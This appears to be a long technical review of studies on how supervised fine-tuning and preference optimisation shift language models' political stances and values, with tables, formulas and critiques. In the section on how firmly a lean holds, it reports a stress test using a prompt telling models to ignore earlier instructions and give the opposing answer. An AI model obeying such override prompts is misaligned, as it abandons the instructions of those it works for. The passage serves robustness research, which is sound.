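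Wording still affects newer models' answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differ only in politically loaded terms. In one pair, one question refers to military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" and the other to military assistance "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

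| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Closed models aren't always more stable. GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while the other two closed models did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text figure for the open-weight models depends on which language model judges the answers, and ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across three judges.

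A model that reverses its stance when the wording changes isn't always making a mistake. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't strictly equivalent. "Unprovoked invasion" implies who is to blame, and someone who accepted that claim would have more reason to support sending help. Still, the experiment shows that a model's stance under one wording may not hold under another that real users would also choose.

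### What a stance leaves out

Two answers can oppose a policy for different reasons. One might oppose rent control because it could reduce the supply of housing and hurt poor tenants, and another because owners should be free to set their own prices. Both count as opposition, although the first expresses concern for tenants and the second for property rights. An answer in favour of rent control could express the same concern for tenants.

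A change in a model's stance doesn't show which value changed, or whether only its beliefs about the facts did. Röttger and colleagues had this problem interpreting their IssueBench results. On 17 of the 20 issues for which they had data on US voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They note that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, and that their data can't distinguish this from a partisan leaning.

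Neutrality is just as ambiguous. On a scale with only "support", "neutral" and "oppose", a more neutral score could mean that a model sets out both sides more often or that it avoids the question more often. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the answers that didn't fit the Political Compass Test and found that 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and 6 refused to answer. Bhatia and colleagues found that models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and suggest that this is because WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended towards neutral answers in the style of a refusal.

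How researchers count refusals can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model gives 40 supportive answers, 10 opposing ones and 50 refusals. Its support is 40% if refusals count as neutral, but 80% if researchers exclude them, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues do in their stance analyses. Training that only made the model refuse less could then look like a change of opinion when refusals count as neutral, but not when they are excluded.

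### Reading a reported shift in values

Comparing two versions of a model is usually more reliable than describing where one model stands. If researchers train two copies on opposite opinions and ask both the same questions, any effect of the wording applies to both copies and partly cancels out. When a single model is described as left-leaning or as caring little about justice, there is no second copy to cancel out the effect of the wording.

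Even a comparison between models can mislead if training also changes how they answer. WildChat's answers are much longer than Alpaca's, and Nair and Wang's results suggest that length alone could alter the values a model expresses. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can mislead too, because the base model may not answer the question at all. Readers should therefore check whether an apparent shift in values is larger than the effect of rewording the questions, and whether it appears in more than one format.

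Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people use a model, extensive robustness checks, and claims limited to the setting tested. By that standard, researchers could conclude that "after training, the model supported immigration more often in short answers to these 50 questions", but they would need more evidence to say that "training made the model pro-immigration".

### Testing empathy and civic reasoning

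Opinion questions are a poor test of empathy. One question in OpinionQA asks how important it is for a top business executive to be compassionate and empathetic. A model could choose "essential" and still reply curtly to someone whose mother has just died. A better test would give the model messages from people in situations like this and have human judges assess whether each reply recognises the person's situation and helps with it. Human judges matter here because, in Arora and colleagues' audit, people rejected most of the empathy labels that a language model gave.

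Measuring civic reasoning also takes more than counting the positions a model takes. For the tenant facing eviction after complaining about mould, a test could check whether the answer gets the law right, separates what is legal from what is fair, and suggests steps the tenant can take. Having the landlord describe the same dispute would show whether the model applies the same standards to both sides. Researchers could then change a relevant fact, such as whether the tenant had stopped paying rent, and separately change only the loaded words. A good answer should change only when the fact does. The test should also continue over several turns, since people in a dispute rarely give all the facts in their first message.

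## Which training stage changes a model's stance

Developers usually run SFT first and preference optimisation second, so a model could acquire a stance in either stage. To separate the effects of the two stages, Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models at regular intervals during training and asked every copy the same 550 questions on 11 topics. The four base models were Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

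Two numbers describe a change in stance. One is the drift magnitude, which is the change in a stance's average probability on a topic between two saved copies of the model, or checkpoints. The probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition add up to one, so when one rises, the other two together fall by the same amount.

The drift time is the share of training steps that pass before a stance's probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If that happens at step 600 of 6,000, the drift time is 0.1. The drift time means little when the probability barely changes, because the probability is then close to its highest or lowest point throughout training.

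### Example answers move stances early

Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and lowered the probability of opposition by 0.26 and of support by 0.12. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of support by 0.15, lowered that of opposition by 0.15 and hardly changed that of neutrality. The other base models shifted in the same directions, but sometimes by less.

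| Base model | Change in neutral answers on immigration after WildChat | Change in support for immigration after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.36 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.31 | +0.07 |

WildChat's effect is therefore much better established than Alpaca's, which nearly disappears with Qwen 3 4B. WildChat's effect was even larger on abortion, where neutrality rose by 0.40 to 0.76. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the 3B Llama base model wrote that it should be legal for the first three months. After training on WildChat, it answered that it had no personal opinions and set out both sides, while after training on Alpaca it answered yes.

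The change came early in training. For the 3B Llama on WildChat, neutrality on immigration had a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so the change was probably complete by the first checkpoint, when the model was about a quarter of the way through its first pass over the conversations.

Bhatia and colleagues also estimated the stances in the training data by having GPT-4o classify examples that resembled their test questions. It labeled 72.3% of the WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. An earlier version of the paper gave 62.8% and 61.9%, so the exact shares are uncertain, but both sets of figures fit the direction in which the models moved.

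The two runs shared a base model, a learning rate and three passes over the data, but the datasets differ in much more than their stances. Their topics and answer lengths differ, as do their sizes and the models that wrote their answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat's 255,751 training examples, and the older text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca's 46,801.

The number of examples probably doesn't explain the neutrality. Over three passes, the Alpaca run went through about 140,000 examples, more than twice as many as the WildChat run had by its first checkpoint, yet the Alpaca model's share of neutral answers on immigration barely moved. Alpaca's answers are much shorter, though, so that run still trained on less text. GPT-3.5's neutral answers in WildChat seem a likelier cause, because the models trained on WildChat reproduced its disclaimers about being an AI language model without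 opinions. Replacing those disclaimers with direct answers and leaving the rest of WildChat unchanged would test this, but Bhatia and colleagues did not try it.

The label "support" is also ambiguous for questions about race. GPT-4o judged the stance of these answers toward the topic "racism", and measured support for it rose by 0.13 when the 3B Llama was trained on Alpaca. GPT-4o may have counted answers agreeing that racism is a serious problem as support for racism. In a later experiment, training the same model on answers written to oppose racism raised its measured support for racism by 0.18, which suggests the same confusion. The results on immigration and abortion are easier to trust because supporting either has a fairly clear meaning.

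### What standard preference data adds

Next, the researchers trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with 60,908 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy of the model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the model to make the chosen answer's average higher by a set margin. The table gives the change in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback.

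| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal drift and conclude that SFT sets a model's values and preference optimisation mostly keeps them. That conclusion is fair for abortion, since SFT on WildChat had raised the 3B Llama's neutrality by 0.73, but it seems too strong for climate change, where the increase was only 0.25. The table probably describes the same model, and if so, SimPO undid almost all of that increase. Most of the lost neutrality under PPO and SimPO became support, while DPO also increased opposition.

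Evidence from larger training pipelines is mixed. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern extends to safety behaviour in Google's models. But *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) finds that safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO, so the preference stage can also change values.

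### Why a value in both answers has little effect

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak drift to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance. To measure the gap, they had GPT-4o estimate the three stance probabilities for each answer and calculated the Euclidean distance between the two sets. For example, a chosen answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and a rejected one with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 are 0.14 apart. Two answers that certainly take opposite sides are 1.41 apart, which is the maximum. In both datasets, most pairs had a distance close to zero, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone or style.

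The gradient of the DPO loss explains why that matters. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair, this step is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The bracket sets the direction of the step, and the factor in front of it sets only the size. That factor starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair and shrinks as $\Delta$ grows.

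Now imagine a simplified model in which a single weight $a$ controls empathy. Let $e(y)$ be 1 if an answer expresses empathy and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that $a$ enters the model by adding $a\,e(y)$ to an answer's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial a} = e(y) - \bar e(x)$$

where $\bar e(x)$ is the model's current probability of giving an empathetic answer to that prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so $\bar e(x)$ cancels and the bracket becomes $e(y_w) - e(y_l)$. This is 1 if only the chosen answer is empathetic, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 if both or neither are. A hundred thousand pairs of empathetic answers would leave $a$ exactly where it was.

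The cancellation is only approximate in a real model, because many weights affect empathy and two empathetic answers differ in wording and warmth. The pair still gives almost no signal about whether to be empathetic, though it might teach the model to prefer one way of expressing empathy to another.

The SFT step for $a$ is $e(y) - \bar e(x)$, with no rejected answer to cancel any part of it. On average, this step equals the share of empathetic answers in the data minus the model's own share, so SFT moves the model towards the data's share and stops once the two match. The same reasoning applies to neutral answers, and it would explain why models moved towards WildChat's mostly neutral stance and then levelled off so soon.

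### Counting chosen against rejected answers

The simplified model can be used to estimate which way a real dataset would push a language model's stance. In their pool of four preference datasets, Arora and colleagues looked at pairs where only one answer expressed a given value, and counted how often that answer was chosen and how often it was rejected.

| Value | Only the chosen answer expresses it | Only the rejected answer expresses it | Difference | Share chosen |
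|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | −4,195 | 46.8% |
| Justice | 1,859 | 1,731 | +128 | 51.8% |

At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the pairs' effects on a value add up. The net effect of the 66,509 empathy pairs is to discourage empathy as much as 4,195 pairs that all opposed it would. The net effect of the 3,590 justice pairs is to encourage justice as much as 128 pairs that all favoured it would. DPO on these labels would therefore start by slightly discouraging empathy, even though empathy is by far the more common value in the answers. Someone who audited the data only by counting how often each value appears would expect DPO to encourage it.

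The imbalance for empathy is far too large to be chance, but the one for justice might be, since 3,590 coin tosses would produce a gap at least that big about 3% of the time.

Even nearly balanced counts can have a large effect on a value if training continues for long enough. In the simplified model, training settles when $a$ has changed by $\ln(31{,}157/35{,}352)/\beta$. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, this change is −1.26, which would cut the odds of an empathetic answer to 28% of what they were. Real training runs may stop well before that point, and other features of the answers also affect the outcome.

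Label noise makes the estimate for empathy less certain. People confirmed only 38% of the empathy labels they checked. If the remaining labels are wrong and are split equally between chosen and rejected answers, the whole imbalance comes from about 25,000 pairs, and raters chose the empathetic answer in 42% of those. If the wrong labels are mostly on rejected answers, there may be no real imbalance.

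Raters may also have rejected empathetic answers for reasons other than the empathy. Suppose a user asks how to get revenge on a former partner, and one answer sympathises and then helps, while the other briefly refuses. A rater who picks the refusal is objecting to the help, but DPO makes both the help and the sympathy less likely. The counts are therefore much better evidence of which way the labels would push a model than of what raters think about empathy.

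Arora and colleagues' counts also show that a dataset can have a large value gap within its pairs and still shift a model's stance very little, because the pairs cancel each other out. Bhatia and colleagues' distance measure ignores direction, so it can't detect this canceling. They cite Obi and colleagues' audit as further evidence of a small gap, but the nearly equal shares in that audit could also come from large gaps in opposite directions.

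One reason for small gaps is how developers produce the candidate answers. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that the answers in standard preference datasets vary too little in their values for a model to learn people's differing preferences from them. Hiring raters with more varied opinions would not fix this unless the answers also varied more.

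### What a reward model takes from the pairs

A value that both answers express equally also has little effect on PPO's reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined what reward models learn when the answers differ.

Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant had trained one on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a text's score, with the other features held constant, and called this the feature imprint.

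The reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones without HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher with it, on scores that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So preference data can change what a reward model rewards when the paired responses differ in the relevant trait, and HH-RLHF was meant to include pairs that differ in harmlessness. The same dataset could still have little effect on a model's stance on immigration.

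The reward model trained on HH-RLHF nevertheless scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the pairs. Many of these pairs seem unclear or questionably labeled. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the raters. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no overall difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. That figure is probably too high, since yes-or-no labels miss differences of degree, but it fits the idea that most pairs differ little in values.

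Tone also affected the reward model's rankings. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a sample of the texts while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it switched from ranking a pair correctly to ranking it incorrectly were 13% higher if the chosen text had become less positive. PPO with such a reward model could make an assistant sound more cheerful without changing its positions.

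### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test whether preference optimisation can change stances at all, Bhatia and colleagues used their 9,453 pairs of opposed answers, which have a large value gap. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both answers in each pair. For the prompt "What can we do to fight climate change?", one answer lists strategies, and the other warns that climate policies can eliminate jobs and raise the cost of living.

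The table shows results on five of the topics for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The first three columns of numbers show the change in support when supportive answers were chosen, and the last three show the change in opposition when opposing answers were chosen.

| Topic | Support, PPO | Support, DPO | Support, SimPO | Opposition, PPO | Opposition, DPO | Opposition, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
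| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Progressive economic policy | −0.02 | +0.77 | +0.34 | +0.06 | +0.63 | +0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

The paper's main text labels the 0.46 for immigration as a change in support, which would mean that training on opposing answers made the model more supportive. The full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

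The DPO results are strong evidence that preference optimisation can override SFT, because the two runs differ only in which answers count as chosen. When the supportive answers were chosen, the model that had previously disclaimed any opinion on abortion began its reply with "As an AI, I support the right to access safe, legal" care. So the weak drift on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF can't be due to a general limit of preference optimisation.

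Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already leans towards but moves the model only partway towards other stances. This holds fairly well for Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned on WildChat, where support for immigration rose by 0.56 in the supportive run and opposition rose by only 0.16 in the opposing run. The pattern is much less clear for the 3B Llama. On six of the 11 topics, including abortion and climate change, opposition rose more in the opposing run than support did in the supportive run. A stance that is already common has less room to rise, which may hide some of the amplification.

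The effect of $\beta$ in DPO is also in dispute. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Judging by the loss function, a smaller $\beta$ should instead move the model further, because the chosen answer needs a much bigger lead over the rejected one before the gradient shrinks. Arora and colleagues' results fit this second view. Their models trained for fairness expressed it in 82% of answers when $\beta$ was 0.01 and in 39% when it was 0.9. The models were also instructed to express fairness, but the instructions were the same at every setting.

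PPO barely changed the stances of models trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and they found larger drifts when they reduced the penalty. PPO had more effect on a model trained on Alpaca. When the preference data favored answers opposing immigration, the model's opposition rose by 0.37 under PPO, compared with 0.26 under DPO. However, the researchers report identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B trained on Alpaca, so one set is almost certainly a mistake, and it isn't clear which model this result belongs to.

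The effect of PPO might depend on the SFT data because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If a model trained on WildChat answers nearly every question about immigration neutrally, there is rarely an opposing answer for the reward model to reward. A model trained on Alpaca more often writes answers that take a side, which PPO can then reinforce. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

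The paper attributes SimPO's smaller drifts to its margin, because training pushes the model less once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by enough. If so, a larger margin should have produced more drift, but the drifts stayed largely the same across the margins tested.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference between the methods is the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method and used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. The comparison is useful to developers who follow the same recommendations, but finding out how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its loss would require running all three methods at several learning rates.

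## What happens when the mix of opinions is varied

Bhatia and colleagues trained models on pairs in which every chosen answer took the same side. Real data are rarely so uniform. In a given dataset, 60% or 90% of the answers about rent control might favour it. Liu and colleagues tested such intermediate balances with their eleven mixes of two groups' opinions. This is the most direct test so far of whether the balance of opinions in fine-tuning data changes a model's answers.

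### The set-up and the scores

The researchers kept the OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. That left 200 questions for Democrats versus Republicans, 156 for college graduates versus people with a high school education or less, and 104 for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

They used half of each set for training and reworded each question 25 times, which gave 2,500 training examples for the party questions. They then tested the models on the original wording of those questions ("covered") and on the other half ("uncovered").

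The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every path started with SFT because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number. Before fine-tuning, they picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. All stages before the last used a balanced mix of opinions, so most of the resulting lean should come from the last stage.

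If $p$ is the share of training examples that reflect group one's opinion, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test answers that match each group's most common answer, the two scores are

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

An agreement score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. A positive amplification score means that the model leans further to one side than its training data do.

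Suppose a model trained on a 70% mix answers 100 questions. It matches group one on 85, group two on 10 and neither on 5. Its agreement score is 85/95, or 0.895, and its amplification score is 0.895 − 0.7, or 0.195. The highest possible amplification at this mix is 0.3, for a model that never matches group two.

Liu and colleagues average amplification over the eight mixes from 10% to 90%, leaving out 50%. A model that always gave the majority opinion would average 0.25, one that matched its data would average 0, and one that stayed in the middle after training would average −0.25.

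### Leaning further than the data

The table averages their results over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.154 | −0.050 |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.165 | −0.066 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.089 | −0.077 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.044 | −0.103 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +0.129 | −0.088 |

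On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path. The exception was Qwen on the education questions after SFT, GRPO and DPO, at −0.057. Llama's agreement score with Democrats was 0.72 after SFT on a mix with 60% Democratic answers, and its score with graduates was 0.97 after SFT on a mix with 80% graduates' answers.

The sequence of training methods affected the results more than the choice of model or pair of groups. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, Llama needed a mix with 80% Democratic answers to reach an agreement score of 0.74, so in that case it leaned less Democratic than its training data.

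Despite the negative scores on uncovered questions, training still moved the models' answers to them towards the majority in the data. Most of this movement happened as the mix went from 30% to 70%, and then it levelled off. The mixes were on average 0.25 away from an even split, and the models' agreement scores on uncovered questions moved 0.22 from the middle for party, 0.20 for religion and only 0.10 for education. One plausible reason is that party opinions are closely correlated, so that someone's view on gun laws helps to predict their view on taxes, whereas graduates' opinions are less correlated.

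The pattern also appeared with other random seeds, with models that had already been through post-training, and when the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. It persisted when they mixed in up to five questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for every opinion question. Amplification after SFT fell slightly at first but didn't keep falling as they added more MMLU questions.

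### How much of it comes from the scoring

Liu and colleagues record only the option a model gives the highest probability. A model that had learned a 70/30 mix of opinions perfectly would therefore have an agreement score of 1, even though it would give the minority's opinion 30% of the time if its answers were sampled randomly.

They checked this with a second score that uses all the probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all after SFT, but didn't disappear. They conclude that taking the top answer doesn't cause the amplification. The check is weaker than it looks, because the second score compares the model with each group's full survey answers, which are often similar. Suppose group one splits 60 to 40 on a question and group two splits 40 to 60. A model that reproduces a 70% mix exactly splits 70 to 30, which is 0.1 away from group one and 0.3 away from group two.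 The difference, 0.2, equals the distance between the groups, so the model gets the highest possible agreement score, 1, and again appears to amplify.

The evidence for real amplification is stronger for DPO. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where one option has all the probability. With a balanced mix, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. On a question with two options, 0.7 would mean a probability of about 95% for one of them, so sampled answers would rarely express the minority's opinion.

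Reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification. The training answers included 60 to 120 words of reasoning that led to the chosen option, and the models wrote their own reasoning before picking one. Their agreement scores then followed the mix almost one for one, while confidence stayed near 1 at every mix. The models seem to have firmly chosen one side of each question, taking the minority's side about as often as the training data did. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the figures for direct answers may overstate the amplification their users would see.

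### Opinions or option numbers

Reversing the order of the options raised a more serious doubt. If "a great deal" had been option 1 in training, it became the last option in this test. A model that had learned an opinion should have switched to the new number, but in most cases the agreement scores now moved the opposite way as the mix changed, which means that the models largely kept to the old numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the mix, slightly after SFT and much more on longer paths.

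Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned preferences tied to the option labels, and point out that ordinary post-trained models are also sensitive to the order of the options. But these label preferences limit what the experiment shows about values. It is good evidence that training can turn a 70% majority among labels into something closer to unanimity, but weaker evidence that the models adopted a group's outlook. Even some of the shift on uncovered questions could come from a tendency to pick higher or lower numbers. On the covered religion questions, for example, evangelicals' most common answer had the higher number 67% of the time.

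Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided this problem by showing the options in both orders and averaging the probabilities. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions that set one cultural value against its opposite, such as individualism against collectivism, with every training example on the same side. After SFT, the models picked the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two areas kept out of training. They also favored that side when they answered in their own words. Multiple-choice training can therefore teach more than which option number to pick, but this experiment used only one-sided data, so it can't show whether a 70% mix would generalize as widely.

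### Why training can favour a majority

In theory, preference optimisation amplifies the majority view. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with two possible answers, where 51% of raters prefer the first. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher score, $r_1$, than the second, $r_2$. If the assistant gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2$, which rises with $q$ because $r_1$ is larger. The best policy is therefore to give the first answer every time, and the other 49% of raters have no influence on the result. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually vanish, preference collapse.

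Real training usually adds the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the optimum with this penalty, for both reward-based training and DPO. In terms of odds, their result is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

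where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 80% prefer the first answer, their odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one, so a model that started out even would give that answer 99.9999% of the time. A 60% majority becomes 98%, and even a 51% majority becomes 60%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and smaller values amplify more.

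The first factor in the formula also matters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that the SFT model gives only 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would still give that answer only 14% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give it 87% of the time. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B and found that the reference model often gave one answer nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer answers are much less likely than shorter ones. In such cases, the collapse can favour the answer that the SFT model already favoured.

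Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. blame the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The 51% example supports the second view, because the collapse there is complete without any penalty. But the first group is right that the penalty is a poor remedy, since it pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour instead of the actual split of opinion among raters.

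In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small, older models on conflicting opinions from the same country. During training, the chosen answer's margin over the rejected one grew for majority opinions, but for minority opinions it stayed negative and fell further.

These formulas describe the end point of unlimited training, but a real run with GRPO can stop far short of it. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with no penalty, which in theory should have led to complete collapse, yet the paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. They suggest that GRPO ran out of training signal, because it learns from differences in reward among the answers to a prompt. If a model gives one option 99% of the time, all eight sampled answers agree in 92% of cases. This would also explain why amplification was lowest when DPO came first, since DPO had already made the models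 confident.

### When balanced data restore balance

A developer who finds that a model leans to one side might train it further on a balanced corpus. To test this approach, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on every mix.

After a second round of SFT, the agreement score always crossed 0.5 at a mix between 40% and 60%, whatever the model's starting lean. This fits with SFT moving a model towards the shares of opinions in its data.

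DPO on balanced data changed the models' leanings little, as the formula above predicts. At $p = 0.5$ the second factor is 1, so the odds don't change. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.1, lowering an answer's probability from 99% to 50% would require 61% of the pairs to favour the other side, or 67% if it started at 99.9%. The results were close to this prediction. The version of Llama trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic preferences, became roughly neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic from 80%.

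GRPO couldn't remove that version's Republican lean with any mix, even one that always rewarded the Democratic answer, presumably because the model almost never sampled that answer. GRPO did better when the starting point was less extreme. With balanced data, however, it doesn't push the model toward balance, because each group's answer is rewarded half the time and the effects cancel on average.

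Training paths with both DPO and GRPO preserved the most of the original lean. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's did not reach equal agreement at any mix. With DPO last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. The comparison with shorter paths isn't quite fair, because every stage before the last used the original lopsided mix, which left two rounds of lopsided training to undo instead of one.

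Adding balanced data is therefore sound advice for developers using SFT, but not for those using DPO or GRPO. The path from SFT through DPO to GRPO had the lowest amplification but also retained its initial lean most strongly, so the method that amplifies least isn't the easiest to correct.

### How firmly a lean holds

Two models with the same agreement score can react differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues trained 297 versions of Llama along different paths and then pushed each towards the opposing group's answers. Among the answers that matched the model's preferred group, the flip rate is the share that switched to the other group's answer. The table covers models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training.

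| Lean after the first stage | Prompt presents the opposing answer, sometimes as the common view | Prompt says to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing answer | Researchers halve the last stage's changes to the weights | Researchers fine-tune on 40 opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |

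Models that started neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt, and the same was true of Qwen and OLMo. Models whose lean had been reversed were hard to sway with a prompt but much easier to change through their weights. The 59% figure is unsurprising, since halving the stage that reversed a lean should bring some of the old lean back. The 37% figure is more informative because it suggests that the models partly retained their earlier opinions, which were easy to restore. If a developer corrects a lean and then lets customers fine-tune the model, the lean could return.

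Resistance to such prompts is partly good, since an assistant shouldn't adopt every opinion a user mentions. But users may have good reasons to ask for another point of view. Dierking and colleagues told their one-sided models to answer from the opposing perspective, and this worked less and less well as training went on. This was mostly because the models had become worse at telling which of the two options expressed the requested view, not because they refused. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability and mostly left the models' default answers unchanged. A developer could therefore keep a chosen default without losing the other perspectives.

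### Passing a lean on through ordinary tasks

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's lean passes to the student when the training data have nothing to do with opinions. They took pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three sources: MMLU, WinoGrande (a test of working out what a missing word refers to) or GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). They trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on these answers and then gave the students the opinion questions.

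On average, the two teachers' students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every source of questions, every kind of student and every training path, but the effect was small. On covered questions, the paired teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on a 100-point scale, while their students' scores were 5.6 points apart for OLMo, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen.

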